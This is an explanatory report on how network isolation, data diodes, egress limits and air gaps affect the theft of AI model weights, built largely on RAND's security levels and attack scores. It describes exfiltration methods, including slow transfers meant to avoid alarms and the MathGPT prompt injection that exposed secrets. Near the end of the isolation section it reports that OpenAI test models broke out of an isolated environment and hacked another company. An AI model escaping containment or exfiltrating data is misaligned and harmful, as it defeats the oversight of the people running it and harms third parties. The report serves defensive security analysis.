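# How network connectivity determines the difficulty of stealing a trained AI model

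## What model weights are, who tries to steal them, and the steps of a theft

A modern AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text, images or other data and change the weights slightly after each batch, so that the outputs gradually improve. When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file, or often dozens of files, which together hold what the model has learned.

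Running a trained model to produce answers, called inference, requires the weights, a powerful enough computer, and software that combines the weights in the right order. Someone who has all three can run the model anywhere in the world, without the developer's involvement, and get answers as good as those the developer's paying customers get.

A company that sells access to a model but wants to keep the model to itself must therefore stop others from copying the file. Part of that job is deciding how to connect the computers that hold the file to other systems. They can sit on an ordinary company network with Internet access, behind a channel that lets only a little data out, or behind an air gap. An air gap means the computers have no physical connection to other systems, so data crosses only when someone deliberately carries it over. Each arrangement changes what an outside thief has to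 do, and the more restrictive ones also make the model harder for its owner to use.

### Why a copy is enough

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. The main public study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the American research organisation RAND, gives figures that are now old but show the gap. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the computing cost of running a model, called inference, at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

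Besides computing power, a thief needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND considers this the lesser obstacle. An architecture takes little information to describe, many engineers have to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

A stolen copy is in one respect more useful than legitimate access, as Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). A developer that serves a model over the Internet can watch for dangerous requests, but it can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. The holder of the weights can also undo the developer's training that makes the model refuse certain requests.

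No one can undo the theft, either. The original file stays where it was, so its owner may not notice, and the thief can easily make more copies. A company can change leaked passwords, but if its weights leak, training a new model won't stop the old one from working for whoever has it. Weights have probably leaked twice already from models that were near the front of the field. RAND points to press reports of leaks from Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024, though it treats only one as a clear case.

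According to Nevo, how long a stolen model stays valuable depends on the thief's purpose. For a country trying to keep up in a technological race, the model loses value as it goes out of date, though he thought it might still bring years of advantage. A model that can help someone do "something terrible" today can still give that help after its developer releases a better one.

None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Rivals can also imitate a closed model by sending it huge numbers of queries, but they end up with a different model, not the original weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this.

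### How large the file is

The size of the file follows from two numbers, how many parameters the model has and how many bits the developer uses to store each one:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte (TB), at 8 bits per parameter, and 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits, known as quantization, somewhat reduces the model's quality. Either the developer or a thief can do it.

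This one-terabyte model is illustrative, but its size is realistic. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, has the same number of parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). So does Kimi K2.6, which NVIDIA offers in a 4-bit version (*Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*, 2026). Other open-weight models of 2026 are larger. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which it calls the largest open-weight model up to that July, and 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8, then still a preview.

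| Model | Parameters | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative model | 1 trillion | 1 TB | 500 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 1 TB | 500 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 TB | 800 GB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 TB | 1.2 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

The sizes come from the formula, which gives slightly low figures. According to Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* (2026), the company stores the weights in a 4-bit format. The formula therefore gives 1.4 TB, but the published files total 1.56 TB. Such formats also store a scaling factor for every small block of weights, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision, which probably accounts for the difference.

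A thief who wants Kimi K3's full abilities needs nearly all of the file containing its 2.8 trillion parameters. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but which ones it uses changes from one token to the next.

A terabyte of data fits on a pocket-sized drive, but it is too much to memorise, read out over the telephone or send by email. Many of an AI company's other secrets are far smaller. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, point out that a valuable training technique can leak through a casual conversation, whereas a company can gather its weights on a few guarded servers. RAND also assumed in 2024 that the size of leading models makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. If limits on a network connection can protect any of a company's secrets, they are most likely to protect the weights.

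### The four steps of a theft

RAND describes attackers as having to "reach, gain access to, and exfiltrate" the weights. Nevo, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, added that they also have to avoid detection. That makes four steps:

1. Reach the network. The attacker needs some foothold among the computers that can communicate with the ones holding the weights, for instance an employee's infected laptop.
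2. Gain the ability to read the weights. The file may be encrypted, or open to only a few accounts, or locked inside a device that runs the model without releasing it. The attacker has to steal the right credentials or find a flaw in the protection.
3. Get the data out. Security specialists call this exfiltration. Here it means moving hundreds of gigabytes to a place the attacker controls.
4. Stay undetected long enough. Defenders who notice an intrusion can cut it off. But since nobody can undo a theft, the secrecy only has to last until the final byte has left.

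The SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, followed these steps against targets other than AI models. Nevo attributed it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor in software updates from SolarWinds, whose products many organisations ran on their networks. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers selected more than 200 for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. On those networks, the malware stayed inactive for about two weeks, then contacted the attackers' servers for instructions, which included spreading to other machines and sending back emails and documents. According to an estimate Nevo gave, the access went unnoticed for about 14 months.

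The malware came in through an Internet connection, and the stolen documents went out through one. This fits the thesis that network connectivity matters most in weight theft for reaching the network and getting the data out. Cutting the connection removes the attacker's usual way in and out. It does much less to stop an attacker from reading the weights, because encryption and account permissions work in much the same way on an isolated machine as on a connected one. Connectivity affects detection indirectly. If a slow connection stretches the copying from hours to months, the attacker has to stay hidden for months.

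An obvious weakness of the thesis is that attackers do not have to use a network. They can bribe an employee, tamper with equipment before it is delivered, or have someone walk out with a drive. How easy these methods are depends a great deal on the attacker. If they are easy, cutting the connection mostly redirects the attack to them.

### Who the attackers are

RAND's 2024 study supplies the usual vocabulary for discussing weight theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, according to its methodology chapter (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, including eight in information security. Six were government specialists in national security, and the rest were security professionals from industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published cases, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct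 methods that could help someone steal weights. They range from exploiting outdated software to armed break-ins, and include gaining digital access to air-gapped networks.

To say who could use which method, RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. They mark points along a continuum, and each class can do everything the classes below it can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in full:

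| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
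| OC4 | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The budget covers a single operation and excludes what the attacker already has, which for a state can include tools and access built up over decades and the power to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. That is plausible, given that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a press account RAND cites.

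The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror the five classes. RAND attached to each level a list of protective measures, and one measure for the weights gives an idea of each:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateurs (OC1). The weights stay inside the organisation, under basic access controls.
- SL2 can likely thwart most opportunistic professionals (OC2). The weights sit only on servers, and the organisation keeps track of every copy.
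- SL3 can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3). Authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult.
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4). Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations (OC5). Outside production use, the weights sit on a completely isolated network.

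RAND describes a system at SL5, its highest security level, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" stop attacks, which is weaker than the "can likely" it uses for lower levels. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an Internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Limits on the network connection become central at SL4 and SL5, the levels meant for state attackers.

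The experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers condensed the ratings into what they call a conceptual "center of mass". The ratings assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they do not measure anyone's chances against a well-guarded AI laboratory. Eight of the 38 vectors were rated probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

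The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and about the measures for SL1 and SL2. They agreed much less about states, partly because public evidence is scarce. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Some interviewees believed that the SL3 measures would already be enough to stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

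## Degrees of network connection, from open access to an air gap

Most computers that hold weights have a restricted connection to the Internet. The table below lists six arrangements, from the most open to the most closed, with a separate row for each direction of a one-way link. A cluster is a group of computers that work together to run a model, and a gateway is a computer that all traffic to and from the cluster must pass through. An egress limit caps how much data may leave in a given time. A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

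| Arrangement | What can enter | What can leave | How fast data can leave | Who must act for data to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server reachable from the Internet | Anything anyone sends | Any file the server can read | Full speed of the connection | Nobody |
| Server on an internal network that has Internet access | Anything another machine on the network passes on | Any file, by way of another machine | Full speed of the connection | Nobody, once an attacker controls a machine on the network |
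| Cluster behind a text gateway | Prompts | Text | As fast as the model generates text | Nobody |
| The same cluster with an egress limit | Prompts | Text, up to the cap | For example, 5% of the weights' size per year | Nobody, below the cap |
| One-way link pointing inward | Any data | Nothing through the link | Zero | Nobody for data going in; a person for data coming out |
| One-way link pointing outward | Nothing through the link | Any data | Full speed of the diode | Nobody for data coming out; a person for data going in |
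| Air gap | What people carry in | What people carry out | Depends on what people carry; for example, at most 50 GB a month | A person, every time |

"Nobody" means data crosses automatically, without anyone on the owner's side doing or approving anything. The 5% figure comes from SL4 of RAND's security levels, and the 50 GB figure comes from SL5.

### From an open server to a text gateway

A typical office computer belongs in the second row. A firewall, which filters traffic at the edge of a network, usually blocks connections started from outside but allows those started from inside, because employees need to open web pages. Malware on an employee's laptop can therefore contact the attacker's server as if it were fetching a page. The reply contains the attacker's next instruction, as in the SolarWinds operation, which lets the attacker control a computer that can't be contacted directly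 from outside.

Weights are even more exposed when they are kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops. In the talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes do this, though the practice would probably become rarer. Copying the 500 GB version of the one-trillion-parameter model from such a machine would take about 67 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second.

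A text gateway removes the direct route to the file. In RAND's version, part of SL3, customers can send only text and receive only the tokens the model produces or the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Researchers who want to train the model further get a different gateway, which passes the numbers a training step needs at the model's first and last layers, but not the weights in between.

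Repeated requests can reveal all of a model's weights even if no single reply contains the whole file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position. Anyone who can call the function often enough can collect every weight, so the owner has to check what many replies could reveal together.

Output can be large even when it is restricted to text. A service that generates a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out roughly 350 GB a day, so a gateway with an egress limit has its own row in the table. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance a cable that can't carry data any faster, and the cap covers all network connections together. For the 500 GB file, a cap of 5% a year would allow 25 GB, or just under 800 bytes a second. RAND offers the 5% only as an example and wants more research on where to set the threshold.

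### Sending commands in and getting data out

The word "connected" covers two properties: whether an attacker can send commands to the system that holds the weights, and how much data can leave that system. An ordinary network link allows both commands in and data out. Even a simple download involves traffic in both directions, because the receiving computer constantly acknowledges the data it gets.

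Attackers need interactive access and outgoing capacity at different stages. While they look for the weights and try to get permission to read them, they benefit from being able to send a command, see the result and try something else, which takes very little data. When they later copy the weights out, they may need few further commands but a lot of outgoing capacity. A link that is too slow for copying the weights can therefore still be fast enough for the earlier stage.

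The type of connection doesn't always show whether commands can get in. A text gateway should keep them out, but text can turn into commands if the software behind the gateway handles it carelessly. RAND cites MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to turn users' questions into Python code. Using only text prompts, an attacker got the model to write code that exposed the application's environment variables, settings where programmers often store passwords and keys.

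RAND's SL4 has separate measures for limiting what leaves the cluster and for keeping commands out. The egress limit restricts what leaves even if an attacker has taken over the whole cluster. To keep commands out, RAND wants all traffic to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code and accepts only requests to run the model or, where necessary, to train it. Neither measure can replace the other, because a cluster with a strict egress limit can still let in someone who wants to tamper with the model, and a gateway that blocks every command may still send out 350 GB of text a day.

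### What a data diode protects

A data diode lets data flow between networks in only one direction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "unidirectional gateway" as another name for the device in its definition of *Data Diode*. NIST's entry for *unidirectional gateway* describes software combined with hardware that is physically unable to send anything back to the source network. One common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other, so an attacker who takes over the software still can't reverse the flow.

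The software is needed because most programs are designed to receive replies, which can't come back through a diode. On the sending side, it imitates the distant server and supplies the missing acknowledgements. On the receiving side, it rebuilds the data, for instance as a copy of a database.

The direction of the diode determines what it protects. Both NIST definitions come from its guide to securing industrial systems, where an outward diode is often more useful. Engineers in an office can read a power station's instruments, but nobody can use the link to send commands to its turbines. An outward diode leaves the main danger to weights in place, because malware that got in some other way, perhaps inside a tampered software update, could send the whole file out at the diode's full speed. The malware would only have to carry its instructions with it, since no new ones could reach it through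 the link.

An inward diode is better suited to keeping a secret. GCSB's *Diodes*, part of the New Zealand government's information security manual, describes a diode's purpose as protecting the more highly classified of two systems. Data can move from the less classified network to the more classified one but not back, so weights stored on the more classified network can't leave through the link.

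Systems behind an inbound-only diode are still exposed to malicious code that arrives with legitimate data. The code can damage the model, or prepare a copy of the weights and keep it until there is another way out. But the attacker gets no reply through the diode to show whether the malware arrived, whether it found the weights, or why it failed.

A model behind an inward diode can't send its answers to anyone on the other side. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, avoid this problem by running the model on the user's own terminal, which receives data by broadcast or through a diode and has no return path to any network. They argue formally that this reduces the threats to the terminal, though only for the kind of attacker they define. They have filed a provisional patent application on parts of the design. Their approach also puts a copy of the weights on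 every terminal, and each copy has to be guarded.

A company with distant customers has to both receive and send data. With diodes, each direction needs its own path, which according to GCSB makes an attacker's task much harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies diodes to facilities that run AI models for others, together with strict partitions inside the system and mathematically verified communication rules. RAND considers such centres feasible with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use, partly because of their limited connectivity.

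With two diodes pointing in opposite directions, an attacker may still be able to send commands in through one and get data out through the other. The benefit is that the owner can inspect and restrict each path separately, but the outward path still needs an egress limit.

### What counts as an air gap

The US government's definition of an air gap comes from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), which was written for Internet engineers. Two systems have an air gap between them if they are not physically connected and any logical connection is not automated, so that data crosses "only manually, under human control". In Shirey's example, two computers are on opposite sides of a room and a person carries a disk from one to the other.

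CNSS (2015), the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems, repeats this definition word for word and credits the earlier glossary. NIST's *Glossary* draws its entries from the committee's glossary and NIST's own publications. NIST cautions readers not to treat the entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions, so using the term differently is not necessarily a mistake.

Two computers linked by Wi-Fi have no cable between them, but the definition's second condition still excludes them because data crosses the link automatically. Adding the words "or wirelessly" would make the definition clearer. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a proposal to do this from a discussion among browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates. The second condition also excludes the terminal that Srinivasan and Vasu describe as air-gapped, because broadcast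 data reaches it without anyone carrying it there.

The definition does not limit how much data people may carry. Someone who takes an hour to walk a one-terabyte drive to another building moves data at about 2.2 gigabits per second, not counting copying time. This is more than twice the speed of the office connection above.

To keep weights in, an owner therefore has to limit what leaves the air-gapped network. At SL5, RAND would let at most 50 GB a month leave a completely isolated network, by all routes combined. Several people would have to review and approve anything that leaves, and the storage device carrying it could have a capacity of no more than 1% of the weights' size. For the 500 GB file, that is 5 GB, or about one DVD.

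This monthly allowance adds up to 600 GB a year, more than the entire file and 24 times the 25 GB that the SL4 example allows. SL5 keeps the SL4 cap for any continuous connection, so the larger allowance is for data that people carry. RAND evidently relies more on those people reviewing the data, and on transfers being rare, than on limiting the number of bytes.

### Cases that are hard to classify

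The "private" in "private cloud" usually refers to who can use the computers or see the data on them, not to whether they are isolated from a network. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes services that work inside trusted execution environments, which encrypt a computer's memory so that even a cloud provider with full control of the server can't read it. The operator can encrypt the weights in the same way, which makes them harder to read. But customers still send prompts and get answers over a network, so such a service is at best as isolated as a cluster behind a text gateway.

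Some people also speak of "logical" air gaps, which TechTarget's *air gapping* describes as separation through encryption and role-based permissions. This fails Shirey's first condition when both sides share a network. RAND's SL4 is stricter than either of these arrangements. It calls for physical separation, with at least a separate room for the AI company's hardware, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this.

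Another difficult case is an isolated network that joins several sites by encrypted links. The sites exchange data automatically, so there is no air gap between them. Whether an air gap surrounds the whole network depends on the route the links take. If they run through a telephone company's equipment, the network is physically connected to the outside world. The encryption devices at each end then have to reject data from outsiders and prevent them from reading what the sites send. The network's isolation depends on those devices working, which would not be true if it had no physical connection to the outside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls a network with such links air-gapped.

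A machine that staff update by USB stick meets Shirey's definition of an air gap, but the person who carries the stick controls when it crosses and may not know what is on it. NIST's *logical perimeter* entry, also taken from the 2015 committee glossary, uses "air gap" differently, to mean the place where a suitable authority reliably reviews a system's output before it goes further. Anyone who receives unreviewed output is inside the system's perimeter. If nobody checks the stick, the perimeter includes every computer that later reads its files.

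A USB stick carried back and forth is also a slow two-way connection. It can bring in commands and take out results, though each exchange may take days. Staff could make the connection one-way by bringing in updates on write-once discs and destroying each disc afterwards. Avoiding all crossings would mean going without updates. According to TechTarget, administrators of air-gapped systems have to download and install updates by hand, and software can fall out of date if they become lax.

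Finally, a network documented as isolated can still be connected by accident, for example when a technician plugs in a laptop that has a mobile connection. While the laptop is plugged in, the network belongs in the second row of the table. Such accidents are not rare even on classified networks, where one expert told RAND of about 300 unintended connections a year. Isolation can also fail without such a device. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing in a "highly isolated" environment had reached the Internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

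Owners therefore have to test a network's isolation as well as design it. At SL4, RAND recommends testing the protected network from inside with software that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a server on the Internet. If the software reaches the server, the network has a connection that its owner didn't intend. RAND also recommends having a team search for less obvious ways out, starting from the machines that hold the weights.

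## How outsiders steal from an internet-connected system

Outsiders trying to steal weights from a connected system usually break into an employee's computer first, then move from there to the computers that hold the weights. The computers that hold the weights may accept only a few accounts, but employees read email, browse the web and install software on machines that can contact those computers, directly or through other machines.

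### From the first foothold to the upload

An appendix to RAND's 2024 study collects real cases of the common ways in:

- Phishing. The attacker sends an employee a message that leads to a fake login page, which collects the password. Asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app, doesn't always help, because criminals can rent a service that gets around it for a reported $400 a month.
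- Stolen credentials. Programmers often leave passwords and access keys where outsiders can read them. About 5.5 of every 1,000 changes that programmers upload to GitHub, a code-sharing site, contain such a secret.
- Unpatched flaws. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into systems through flaws that were already public by 2012.
- Zero-days. These are software flaws that the vendor and the wider security community don't yet know about, so no patch exists. Individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million.
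- Suppliers. The thieves who took customer data from the US retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to Target's network.

LastPass, a company that stores its customers' passwords, lost data through a chain of such steps. The attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, though a patch had existed for more than two years. They then installed a program that recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the password it captured to open sensitive company material.

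A thief could use an infected laptop to reach a model's weights. The laptop may hold saved passwords, cookies that keep its owner logged in, and internal documents that list the servers where the weights are. Each account the attacker takes over may lead to others. Intruders at the Sands hotel company got into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials, and used them to compromise the rest of the network.

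RAND was particularly concerned about emergency accounts. Even in a system with many layers of protection, these accounts may let staff in operations or the legal department obtain every encryption key, and some of those staff know little about security. An attacker who found a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server would not need such an account.

The upload can be the quickest step. Its duration is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. For a one-terabyte file and a connection of 10 gigabits per second:

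8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

This assumes the attacker can use the whole connection. Storing the same model at 4 bits per parameter halves the transfer time to less than seven minutes.

Few security teams can react that fast. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to some of its models. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A 10-gigabit connection can carry 6.75 TB in that time, enough for six copies of the one-terabyte file.

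An attacker can avoid a visible spike in traffic by sending the data out slowly. Sending one terabyte over 30 days takes about 3 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one video stream. Alarms triggered by sudden jumps would probably miss this, which is one reason to cap the total amount of data that may leave the system.

### How likely each attack is to work

RAND's scores for attack vectors represent ranges for the probability that an attack succeeds. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Each score covers a single operation against a single company with only basic, widely available security. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. The scores also take into account that some attackers could carry out an attack but would consider it too expensive or risky.

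The table gives RAND's scores for attacks outsiders can carry out remotely. It leaves out attempts to reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 lone professionals, OC3 criminal syndicates and insiders, OC4 standard state operations, and OC5 top-priority state operations.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
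| Known flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Phishing and other social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extending illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weaknesses in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
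| Deliberate backdoors in security products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coding errors in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Secret material that undermines a security protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Configuration mistakes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure ways to log in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
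| Sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompts that make a system run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code in the company's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors that hold the company's data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Amateurs score 4 or 5 on none of the 22 attacks, lone professionals on two, OC3 attackers on ten, standard state operations on 14 and top-priority state operations on 18. The largest increase is from lone professionals to OC3 attackers, a class below state operations. Insiders may account for part of that increase, because each score describes the most capable attacker in its class, and someone who already works at the company can extend their access more easily than a criminal gang abroad.

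Between OC3 and OC4, the scores for using large numbers of zero-days, wiretapping and exploiting less secure copies of the data each rise by two points. Most others rise by one point or stay the same. Deliberate backdoors are the only attack that scores 1 for every non-state class and higher for states. In remote attacks, then, states mostly use the same methods as skilled criminals, but they succeed more often and have a much larger supply of zero-days.

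A company can be unsafe despite a low score, because many attackers may try. If five independent operations each have a 20–40% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is between 67% and 92%.

### Why ordinary defences may fail against a state

Companies usually protect connected systems with several layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still has to get through the next. RAND argues that this works much less well against an attacker with many zero-days. An attacker with two may get stuck after two layers, while an attacker with 50 probably has one for each layer and another for the software meant to detect the intrusion. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

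States can build a stock of zero-days without buying them one at a time. Chinese law requires people who discover a zero-day to tell the state before the company whose product has the flaw. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it knows about or keep them for its own use. In 2017, the *Washington Post* reported that leaked documents showed the CIA had zero-days for phones, routers, web browsers and the main computer operating systems.

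These flaws can stay useful for a long time if they are kept secret. A 2017 RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and an outside party detecting it. A state may therefore already have the zero-day it needs and can use it against many targets, so the market price is a poor guide to what an attack costs the state.

These arguments support RAND's judgement that off-the-shelf defences can't keep a capable state out of a connected system. The judgement doesn't rule out better defences. RAND said developers would still have to create several of the measures it lists for SL5, but it left out any that required novel research or might turn out to be impossible.

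The strength of this argument depends largely on how many zero-days a state has for the products an AI company uses. RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but access to large numbers of zero-days was one of the attack vectors they disagreed about most. Some also insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company reduces the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

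Anthropic's assessment in August 2026 was close to RAND's. According to the commentary on its risk report, the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not state attackers who combine new zero-days. The company added that no leading AI developer could stop those attackers.

### Past breaches and leaks

The best-known intrusions into technology companies targeted information other than model weights. In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010, attackers stole trade secrets from Google and other leading US companies. They got in through a targeted phishing campaign, according to RAND. More recently, a loosely organised group called Lapsus$, which included teenagers, used phishing and hijacked phone numbers to get sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and others. Both cases are good evidence that outsiders can get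 from an employee's account to a well-funded company's secrets. They are weaker evidence that outsiders can send a large model out of the company's network, since trade secrets and source code usually take up far less space.

In 2023, Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group based in China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The forged tokens let the group read email at more than 20 organisations, including US government agencies. Microsoft could not determine how the group had obtained the key. Strong passwords and up-to-date software would not have protected these customers, because the failure was at Microsoft, which hosted their email.

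The two leaks of weights that RAND cites happened without a break-in, after Meta and Mistral had deliberately sent the files to other people. Meta was giving the weights of its language model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted them online about a week after the model was announced. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A stricter firewall at either company would not have prevented the leaks. They are a reason to limit who receives a copy, but they provide little evidence about how hard it is to hack into a guarded weight server.

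RAND's count of known cases stops in 2024. In the April 2026 incident at Anthropic's vendors, the contractors could use Claude Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for about two weeks, but they did not get its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found out from an outside tip. A company could also miss a theft of weights or decide not to disclose it, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that no such theft had happened.

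### When someone else's network holds the weights

AI companies often rent the computers that run their models, so the weights sit in data centres owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An attacker who can't break into the AI company may still be able to reach the weights through the data centre owner's network, staff or administrative tools.

In late 2025, a critic accused Anthropic of breaching its own security policy. The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and the critic argued that this had to include teams at the cloud companies. With a senior executive's support, the cloud companies' staff could get physical access to machines running Claude and extract the weights. The critic thought such an attempt unlikely, but saw no exception for it in the policy.

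Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment. A colleague argued that the scenario was out of scope because the policy excluded insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. The two sides never agreed whether a cloud company's employees count as Anthropic's insiders.

A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff can't read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. A critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have often defeated such protections. For theft by outsiders, the defender's point probably matters more. If no administrator can read the weights, a hacker who takes over an administrator's account can't read them either, and a hacker in another country can't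 open the server. But the protection depends on the cloud company's design, which the AI company doesn't control.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. For models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but Anthropic says it can't commit to doing so alone. Under earlier, stricter versions, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

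According to the commentary, the August risk report still counted corporate espionage as in scope and sophisticated insiders as out of scope, so the argument about cloud staff could start again. The report also said the risk was growing because Anthropic was adding computing capacity at providers whose security varied. It listed ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval for access, network segmentation and limits on outgoing bandwidth. The public version withholds caveats about six of the ten, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strong those controls are.

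### Flaws found by AI

In its 2024 table, RAND marked social engineering, password guessing and attacks on machine-learning software among the attacks it thought could change very rapidly. It did not mark the discovery of zero-days, which has since changed a great deal. Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos 5 to the general public at first because tests showed a large advance in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in the system card for its successor, Mythos 5.1, that the newer model did at least as well across the company's internal cyber tests.

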